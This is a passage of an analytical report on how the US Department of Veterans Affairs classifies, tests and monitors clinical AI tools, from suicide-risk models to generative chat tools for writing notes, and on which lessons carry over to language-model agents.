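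Press accounts of the inventory list REACH VET and STORM among the tools in use but don't give the class of either, and they don't mention the CAN score. Under the rules, REACH VET and STORM both seem fairly clearly high-impact. VA could argue that a REACH VET flag isn't a principal basis for anyone's treatment. But the flag is nearly the whole basis for deciding whose chart a clinician must open that month, and the programme would have little purpose if that decision didn't significantly affect health. The inventory has a separate label for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, but VA gave it to none of its uses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. So if VA accepts that the two models fall under patient risk assessment, they must be among the 215 high-impact uses.

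The CAN score is harder to classify because it has several uses. It looks high-impact when a score of 90 determines who gets a case manager, but probably isn't when an office uses it to count palliative care visits. The federal category applies to uses, so a tool with many uses may need several entries.

Counting uses has proved difficult. GAO found in December 2023 that VA's inventory lacked some required information and contained errors, and VA had not carried out the resulting recommendation by September 2025, according to Carol Harris (2025) in *Veterans Affairs*, GAO's written testimony for the House hearing. Harris reported 40 uses for 2023. Worthington told the same hearing that the 2024 total of 227 was "nearly 100 more than the previous year", which implies about 130 for 2023, so the two figures can't describe the same list.

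It is also hard to tell how many of the safeguards are in place. AI Analytics found no answer about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses. The other agencies had only 230 such uses in total, so at least 88 of the blanks must be VA's. These gaps are less serious than they look because 208 of VA's 367 uses were either still in development or already retired, and tools that are not in use need no monitoring. The answers that agencies did give are more informative. Testing was complete for 45 uses and in progress for 82, and ongoing monitoring was in place for 40 and in progress for 87. Agencies reported this information themselves, mostly before the April deadline, so unfinished work was not yet a breach. But the answers suggest that many agencies put AI into use before completing the paperwork.

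VA says it complies, and its press secretary told Military Times that it monitors its deployed high-impact uses and that "any use case that cannot be brought into compliance is discontinued". The inventory doesn't list reasons for the 72 retired uses, so readers can't tell whether any were retired for failing a safeguard or only for losing their funding. GAO officials described what an auditor would need as "Show me, don't just tell me".

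For example, VA reported in STORM's entry that use of the system is associated with a 22% decrease in mortality, according to MeriTalk. The number evidently comes from the STORM trial's adjusted result. The number alone doesn't show how much that result depends on the adjustment, or that mortality was higher among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder.

### Two tools that write the same notes

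These rules are harder to apply to general-purpose chat tools than to risk models. VA provides two chat tools that staff may use with patient information: VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in clinical information, ask for something such as a visit note in a certain format, and copy the result into the patient's record. VA is also piloting an ambient scribe.

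VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates VA independently of its management, began examining the chat tools in October 2025. It found the problem serious enough to send VHA an early warning, published in January 2026 as *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, came out in June 2026.

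| | Ambient scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tool works from | The conversation during a visit | Clinical information and a typed prompt |
| Typical clinical product | A draft note | A draft note or a summary |
| Who has it | Clinicians in a pilot | All VA staff |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Minimum safeguards | Applied | Not required |

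The inspectors could not measure how often clinicians used the chat tools for patient care, because VA has no way to count it. Instead, they looked at an application that two VHA employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical. About seven in ten of the clinical prompts (56) were for writing notes, which the scribe also produces. Another 17 were for summarising, and 6 had some other purpose.

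Enthusiasts chose which prompts to share, so the sample is a poor measure of how often staff use the tools for clinical work. People are more likely to share an elaborate prompt for a psychiatric intake note than a request to shorten an email, so clinical work may make up a smaller share of everyday use than 79 in 135. But the inspectors only needed to know whether staff were using the tools to write medical records, and the prompts show that they were.

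VA's own treatment of the scribe is the best evidence that it misclassified the chat tools. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, rejecting the argument that a note merely records a visit and isn't a principal basis for any decision. The scribe also listens to patients, which might matter because privacy is a separate ground for the label. That would explain extra rules about recording and consent, but not why VA tests the accuracy of the scribe's notes and not of notes written with the chat tools.

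The way agencies report AI makes the gap easy to miss. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies are to provide consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI, instead of a full entry for each use. Military Times found that VA's disclosure listed Copilot Chat alongside products such as Grammarly, for tasks like drafting documents and summarising reports. A description that general doesn't show whether staff use the tool for administrative memos or for clinical notes.

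### How often the notes are wrong

VA does not evaluate the prompts its staff write or the text they get back, so the inspectors took their error rates from a published study of AI-written clinical documentation by Asgari and others. The study reported a *hallucination* rate of 1.5%, meaning false or made-up text that the tool presented as fact. It classified 44% of these hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The tool also omitted 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

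Such rates mean little without a unit. The omission rate is a share of sentences, but VA OIG gives no unit for the hallucination rate, and the difference is large. Take a note of 30 sentences (an invented length). If 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination and 44% of those are major, a note has on average

30 × 0.015 × 0.44 ≈ 0.2 major hallucinations,

or one in every five notes. If instead 1.5% of notes contain a hallucination, about one note in 150 has a major one. A clinic could perhaps live with the second rate. The first would mean that a doctor who drafts 15 notes a day has to catch about three serious errors daily.

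Neither figure describes VA's tools, because the study tested specific models and prompts. Newer models may well do better, though prompts that busy clinicians write themselves may do worse. The inspectors cite research in which prompt wording had a large effect on errors, so they want VA to refine and test prompts centrally. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web, so a question about a recent drug warning could get an outdated answer. VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could search the web.

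Omissions are probably more dangerous than false statements for a clinician who reads the draft before signing it. The clinician has some chance of noticing a false statement, but can find a missing allergy only by comparing the draft with the source, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Why a clean incident record proves little

Hospitals normally learn of such errors through incident reports. VHA and the Defense Department share a system that receives about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

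That is not reassuring, because a report mentions AI only if someone notices the error, knows that a chat tool wrote the passage, thinks that worth saying and files the report. The form had no category for AI. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for one in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never mention the tool, and added, "We don't have the best answer yet."

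A search of incident reports could easily find no mention of AI even if errors in AI-drafted notes were causing harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose clinicians sign 100,000 AI-drafted notes in a year and 1%, or 1,000, contain a major error that nobody corrected. If one in 20 of those errors leads to an incident that staff report, there are 50 reports. If one reporter in 50 realises that AI was involved and writes it down, the system would receive an average of one report a year that mentions AI. By chance, it would receive none in more than a third of years.

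VHA facilities' own reports miss most suicides, so REACH VET relies on death certificates. The chat tools have no equivalent source. VHA also knows which patients REACH VET flagged in a given month, but a patient's record doesn't show whether a chat tool wrote part of it. If VA discovered that a particular prompt regularly made a chat tool omit medication doses, it could not list the affected patients.

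The lack of a label could also affect later risk models. Levis and colleagues suggested using the text of clinicians' notes to find veterans whom REACH VET ranks low. If AI drafts some of those notes and nobody labels them, researchers won't be able to tell whether a change in the notes came from the patients or from the software.

Patient safety staff had little part in any of this. The AI lead at the National Center for Patient Safety described a single meeting about AI with VHA's Digital Health Office, and said further attempts to make contact never led to a joint working group. In its January memo, VA OIG attributed VHA's AI work to an informal collaboration between VA's chief AI officer and the head of VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff. VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The inspectors praised the small teams involved, but it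 is hard to see how three people could have checked the clinical use of a tool open to every employee.

### The case for fast access

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool is like using a search engine, so the user is responsible for the result. The analogy has some merit, since a doctor who looks up a dose online remains responsible for the prescription, and no hospital tests every search its staff might make. VA also had encouragement from OMB, which directs agencies in M-25-21 to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". One VA leader took this as guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Giving staff better access to AI tools is the first of five priorities in VA's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025).

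The benefits of VA GPT could be considerable. In VA's surveys, users report saving two to three hours a week, and more than 70% report greater job satisfaction. These figures are self-reported and cover office staff as well as clinicians. Another reason to release such tools quickly is that if VA had held its own back for a year of testing, some clinicians would probably have pasted patient information into public chatbots, where VA could not control it.

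VA OIG answers that the analogy fails because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool combines and rewrites its sources into new text, such as a record entry based on a transcript of a visit. This is right, and the difference matters most for checking. Someone who follows a search result can see who wrote the page and decide whether to trust it. A generated note doesn't provide that information, and once a clinician has signed it, the next doctor reads it as a colleague's observation. The inspectors also point out that the memo VA relies on requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, so the memo can't justify having none.

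Another weakness of leaving risk management to users is that each clinician sees only his or her own errors. If a prompt leaves out a relevant finding once in 200 notes, a clinician who uses it twice a day may see the fault a couple of times a year and will probably dismiss it as a one-off. Only someone who reviews thousands of notes can recognise the pattern and warn everyone else.

VA leaders considered some safeguards impractical, but testing the shared prompts would take far less time than VA says the tools save. Suppose clinicians ran each of the 56 note-writing prompts on 100 past visits and spent five minutes checking each draft. That would take about 470 hours. If VA GPT's 95,000 users each save two hours a week, they save 190,000 hours a week in total. Even a hundredth of that saving would exceed the testing time within two days. VA would have to repeat the tests when the underlying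 model changed. It couldn't test every prompt that a clinician might invent, but it could tell clinicians to write notes only with prompts that had passed.

The inspectors worked in much the same way. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, with standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and then checked the output against the originals. They also said that their use was not high-impact because AI was never the principal basis for their decisions. A VA clinician could say the same about a note, so anyone who wants to avoid the high-impact classification could easily give this reason. But the inspectors described their checks, while nobody can describe the checks behind a given note in VHA's records.

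### What VA agreed to do

VA OIG made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the ambient scribe should be adapted for chat tools in clinical use.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related incidents.

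VHA agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. A new working group, led jointly by VHA's AI institute and VA's chief AI office, is to write rules for using AI in clinical care. The rules will cover testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, training, openness about where staff use AI, and penalties for misuse. If VHA does all of this, the chat tools will have most of the safeguards required for high-impact AI, even if VA doesn't label them high-impact.

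VA's commitments are weaker than they appear. The second recommendation asks VA only to evaluate whether safeguards should apply, so VA could complete it without changing the classification. In its response, VA promises "appropriate" quality checks but does not mention reclassifying anything. All three items have a target date of April 2027, 15 months after the first warning and a year after the federal deadline for high-impact AI. In the meantime, staff can keep using the tools to write notes. An inspector general can make recommendations and publish reports but can't order VA to restrict the tools.

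After the January memo, VA gave the National Center for Patient Safety a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI in VHA. By the time VHA responded in May, the centre had supplied safety information for the rollout of new AI tools and was leading work to add AI to the incident reporting system. An AI category on the reporting form will help clinicians who know that AI was involved, but it won't help a doctor who reads a colleague's AI-written note that isn't labelled. VHA mentioned "transparency mechanisms" in its response but didn't say whether these include labelling AI-written text in the record. In July 2026 VA OIG still listed all three recommendations as open.

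## Which lessons carry over to more capable AI

VHA's years with risk models could guide how public health systems adopt language models and AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as booking an appointment or answering a message. The argument for applying the old lessons has three premises:

1. VHA's main failures lay in its institutions more than in the mathematics of its models.
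2. The same institutions are now adopting much stronger AI.
3. Stronger AI needs at least the same checks as a risk score.

All three are partly true, and the exceptions affect which lessons carry over.

### How far the failures were institutional

REACH VET's 2017 model missed about 98% of suicides, and better management would have changed that very little. It missed them mainly because it flagged few veterans and many veterans' records showed little sign of danger.

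VHA failed to find out how well REACH VET worked, for institutional rather than mathematical reasons. It launched the programme without a comparison group, kept the same weights for eight years and never published the model's errors by sex.

So the premise is true of learning but not of prediction. If missing information limited the old model, a stronger AI that reads more of the record might achieve what no reform of VHA could.

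### The same institution, but different offices

Different people are in charge of VA's new tools than in 2017. The office that ran REACH VET also evaluated it, whereas VA's technology office and VHA's small AI institute introduced the chat tools to staff without an equivalent evaluation. VA OIG also found that VHA's programme offices and field staff can develop or buy AI without formal approval from either team.

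Health systems can do better by testing an AI tool before expanding its use. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) describes how UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, gave 66 clinicians an ambient scribe at three randomly assigned starting times over 24 weeks. UW Health expanded to more than 600 licences only after seeing the results, and built a dashboard to monitor use and documentation.

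### Where the comparison with a risk score breaks down

| | REACH VET's risk score | A language model or agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | One number per patient | Text of any kind, or an action |
| Who chooses the use | VHA's suicide prevention office | Often each member of staff |
| Number of uses | About 6,300 flags a month | Unknown for VA's chat tools in clinical care |
| How to recognise an error | Compare the list with death records | Usually ask an expert to read the output |
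| Who can change the tool | VHA | Often an outside supplier |
| What happens if it misses a patient | Usual care continues | The tool may have replaced usual care |

The last row matters most. REACH VET adds a review to ordinary care, so a veteran the model misses still has the same appointments and screening as before. An agent that sorts patients' messages replaces the medical assistant who would have read them. If it files a message about chest pain as routine, the patient is worse off than under the old system. A miss rate that is only disappointing in a risk score could therefore be dangerous in an agent. VHA would have to compare the agent with the staff it replaces.

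### Whether stronger AI needs fewer checks

The best AI models of late 2026 can read a long medical record, draft a note from a conversation, write and run software, and work through many steps without help. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One could argue that such a model needs fewer checks than a regression with 61 variables, much as a senior doctor needs less supervision than a student.

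Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or test a program. Clinical notes are harder to check, because two good doctors can describe the same visit differently and a missing detail may not matter until months later. The paper's evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents, so it is only suggestive about medicine.

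Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*. They gave language models 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 8.2% of the messages described a hazard, such as a cardiac problem or worsening substance use. The researchers told the models to err towards escalation, yet GPT-5.5 caught only 32% of the hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2%. On 41 scenarios that physicians wrote, GPT-5.5 caught 85% and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81%.

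Newer models have replaced all three and may do much better. The study also did not measure how many hazards medical assistants miss, so it doesn't show that the models were worse than current practice. But the gap between scripted and real messages is a reason for caution with any model, because a hospital can't tell from a score on tidy test cases how the model will handle the hospital's own patients.

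A stronger model therefore still needs an initial test on local patients to show the health system how useful it is there. But it may not need permanent checks. If an agent missed half as many hazards as staff did over a year, having a nurse reread every message would waste the nurse's time.

### What slow adoption costs

Kapoor and colleagues also warn that preserving the status quo can become a goal in itself and block progress. Patients may be harmed while a health system waits.

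Suppose a language model that read clinicians' notes could produce a list as short as REACH VET's that included 10% of the next month's suicides instead of 1.9%. That would be about 18 of the 179 people who die each month, up from three or four. If reviews prevented one in ten of those deaths, the new list would save about 21 lives a year instead of four, and each year of delay would mean about 17 more deaths. The 10% and the one in ten are invented, but a benefit of this kind is possible, and a rule based only on the risks of new tools would not account for it.

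There is better evidence that AI frees clinicians' time, though the gains so far are modest. At UW Health, burnout fell by 20% and clinicians worked less after hours. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians with scribes completed half an extra patient visit a week. *Beyond Time Saved*, a proposed framework for evaluating these tools, calls the effect on workload real but variable. Reducing burnout is valuable in itself, but half an extra visit a week won't free enough staff time to care for a longer list of flagged patients.

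A careful rollout also doesn't have to be slow. VHA's only randomised evidence on a risk model's effect on patients came from the STORM trial, which required a delay of just six months at half of VHA's centres.

### Test the programme and not only the model

If VHA had staggered the launch of REACH VET, it would have had much better evidence about the program's effect on suicide attempts, though there might still have been too few deaths to measure its effect on those.

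This lesson transfers well to language models, as a trial in Kenya shows. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool read what the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Expert reviewers found that clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, a complete note and a suitable treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

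A health system that had checked only the notes would have declared the tool a success, but the trial hasn't shown that it is either a success or a failure. Agweyu and colleagues' middle estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, and the model cost about four US cents per patient. If the middle estimate is right, a system with a million such visits a year would have 5,000 avoidable treatment failures for each year it delayed adopting the tool. However, the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, as they did for deaths in the STORM trial, which is a reason to run a larger trial before relying on that estimate.

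Choosing an outcome is the hardest part of applying this lesson. REACH VET has an obvious one, but a general-purpose tool that helps with coughs, rashes and high blood pressure does not, and Agweyu and colleagues leave open what its main outcome should be. Deaths and hospital admissions matter in every case, but they were so rare in these clinics that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. VHA, with about six million patients a year, is one of the few health systems that could run a trial of that size.

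### Publish errors by group

VA could probably have settled much of the argument about women and REACH VET by publishing the model's calibration for each sex, using scores and death records it already had.

To find a language model's errors, experts must read a sample of notes, because no database records which notes are wrong. The sample must be large to assess errors in a small group of patients. Basu and colleagues had 165 hazardous messages in total. Hispanic patients made up 3.7% of the people who wrote, so they probably sent about six of those messages, far too few to tell whether a model misses more hazards among them.

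Language models may also treat people differently according to how they write, which a score built from diagnosis codes would not do directly. In the Medicaid study, 59% of real messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of scripted messages. When the researchers showed the models eight similar messages that physicians had already labelled, GPT-5.5's sensitivity rose from 85% to 100% on the scripted messages but fell from 32% to 26% on the real ones. A health system that relied on scripted messages for testing would have adopted the change. Health systems should report errors by reading level and first language as well as by race and sex.

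### Fund the response to each flag

Fewer than a third of the patients newly covered by STORM's wider mandate had a documented review, and more staff time would probably have raised that share.

Language models can make the shortage worse because they produce flags so easily. Basu and colleagues describe two arrangements that caught at least 80% of hazards with clinicians reviewing the flagged messages. One used logistic regression, the same basic method as the 2017 REACH VET model. It caught 85.5% of hazards but flagged 72.9% of all messages. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 72.9% of hazards, so the risk concentration was only about 1.2.

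A clinic that receives 200 such messages a day and spends three minutes reading each (both figures are invented) would need ten hours to read them all. With this screen, staff would read 146 messages in a little over seven hours, and two or three hazardous messages a day would go unread. The time saved would not justify missing those messages, even though the screen met the study's target.

Extra flags don't always change what clinicians do, either. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool showed a red signal, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 28%. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review,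 found very little reliable evidence on how decision support affects workload, and cites one study in which sepsis alerts increased workload.

The lesson changes if an agent can respond to some flags itself. An agent that rebooks a missed appointment saves a coordinator's time, which STORM could not do. The money would then have to pay for checking the agent's work, and a quick look by a clinician may not be enough. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics in 2024 and found harmful advice from the model in 115. Clinicians often failed to filter it out, and in 67 of those cases it ended up in the final record. The same tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 cases, so it may have done more good than harm overall.

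### Re-test on a schedule and after every change

Regular checks would have caught the CAN score's drift early and given VHA a reason to replace REACH VET's weights sooner.

Yearly checks are too infrequent for a language model. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the trial's results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for that time, because newer versions are likely to be better. Similarly, a test of Copilot Chat done before it gained web search would no longer apply to the tool that clinicians use.

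A health system that insisted on a new trial for every version of an AI tool would never adopt anything. It would be more practical to keep a few thousand of its own past cases, with answers experts have agreed on, and rerun the tool on them after each change. A new trial would be necessary only if the results shifted or staff started using the tool differently. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available during the test. The cases must also stay private, or a later model may have been trained on the answers.

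The United Kingdom is moving in this direction. A national commission on AI in health care concluded that regulation should become more "lifecycle-based", according to *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) from the MHRA, the country's regulator of medicines and medical devices. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October. Carrying them out will be harder than accepting them, as VA's unfinished work on its own recommendations shows.

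### Classify by use and not by product

If VA had classified note-writing as a use, its chat tools would have needed the same testing as its ambient scribe.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has stricter rules for scribes. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* explains that, under the regulator's guidance, scribes count as medical devices if they are intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before using it. There is also a national registry of suppliers, for which NHS England requests evidence of benefit in the NHS setting.

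These rules are better than leaving each clinician to manage the risk, but they have weaknesses. The evidence of benefit can be a case study, which is much weaker evidence than a trial. Suppliers certify their own entries in the registry, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on scribes in UK primary care, says that clinicians lack support in verifying a product's regulatory status.

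The English definition also depends on what a product is *intended* for, and a general-purpose chat tool may not be intended for clinical work. A doctor who pastes in a transcript and asks for a note is using the tool clinically, whatever the supplier intended. A rule based on intended use could therefore fail to cover the tools that VA left without safeguards. Kenya's device regulator decided that the tool in the trial there was outside its scope, although the tool advised on diagnosis and treatment.

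Classifying by actual use also has a limit, because no agency can list everything that 95,000 people might ask a chat tool to do. VA could instead define a few uses that always need safeguards, such as writing in a patient's record, and block or log those uses in tools that haven't passed a test.

Safeguards should depend on how a product is used, but products with the same use still need separate tests. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no clear difference. Physicians reported occasional significant inaccuracies with both.

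### A staggered rollout for an agent that sorts messages

If VHA wanted an agent to read patients' messages, send urgent ones to a nurse, and file or answer the rest, it could test the agent much as it tested STORM's wider reviews.

The agent should first sort messages in the background for a few weeks, without anyone acting on the results. If it missed far more urgent messages than staff did, VHA would not go on to use it.

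Researchers would randomise by medical centre, because staff at one centre share an inbox and would change their habits for everyone. At first, no centre would have the agent. Then half of the 140 centres, chosen at random, would switch it on, and the rest would follow six months later. Researchers would compare centres with and without the agent in the same month, adjusting for each centre's earlier results.

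The outcome would be an urgent message that no clinician had opened within four hours. Emergency visits would be easier to count, but by that measure an agent that rightly sent more patients to hospital would look harmful. To identify urgent messages, three physicians who don't know which centres have the agent would each read a random sample of 352 messages per centre, or 49,280 in all. At a minute per message, the three would need about 2,500 hours in total. STORM's researchers got their outcomes from existing records, so an open-ended tool takes more work to evaluate.

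STORM's planners expected about 352 patients at each of 140 centres. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15% relative difference, or 0.9 percentage points, which implies an outcome rate of about 6%. With the same numbers and similar variation between centres, the smallest relative change that a rollout could reliably detect is roughly

0.038 × √((1 − p) / p)

where p is the outcome rate without the agent. The constant is the value that gives 15% when p is 6%. If 8.2% of VHA's messages are urgent, as in the Medicaid study, and staff now leave a quarter of those unopened for four hours (an invented share), then p is about 2.1%.

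| Outcome | Rate without the agent | Smallest detectable change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious adverse event, as in STORM's plan | 6% | 15% |
| Urgent message left unopened for four hours | 2.1% | 26% |
| Hospital admission or death, at the Kenyan control group's rate | 0.4% | 60% |
| Serious injury from a delayed reply (invented rate) | 0.1% | more than double |

VHA could therefore use the rollout to detect whether the share of urgent messages left waiting had fallen from 25% to about 18%, or risen to about 32%. Detecting a relative change of 15% would take at least three times as many messages. If the agent raised the share by a tenth, to 27.5%, VHA would probably not find out.

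The rollout would miss several other harms:

- *Rare injuries*: VHA could count deaths and admissions among everyone who sends a message, not only those in the sample. But most have nothing to do with how staff sort messages, so a few dozen caused by the agent would be lost among them.
- *Harm to a small group*: if women send a tenth of the messages, the sample would include only about 100 of their urgent messages that staff had left waiting. The rollout could easily miss a 50% rise among them.
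- *Bad replies*: the outcome covers how quickly a clinician opens an urgent message, not what the agent tells patients whose messages it answers itself. Physicians would have to read a sample of those replies too.
- *Slow effects*: staff who stop reading messages may lose the skill of spotting trouble. By the time that showed, every centre would have the agent and there would be no comparison group.
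- *A change of version*: if the supplier updated the model halfway through, the result would be an average of two different tools.

The rollout could also fail to reveal a brief fault that affects every centre at once. Medical assistants make mistakes too, but they don't all start making the same one at 70 centres on the same day. Suppose an update leads the agent to file one kind of urgent message, making up 5% of the urgent total, as routine for three days. With 200 messages a day at each of the 70 centres, about 130 more urgent messages than usual would go unopened for four hours. Over the six months, the average share of urgent messages left that long would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To catch such a fault, VHA would need a daily count, by topic, of the messages the agent marks as urgent, and someone with the authority to switch the agent off that day.
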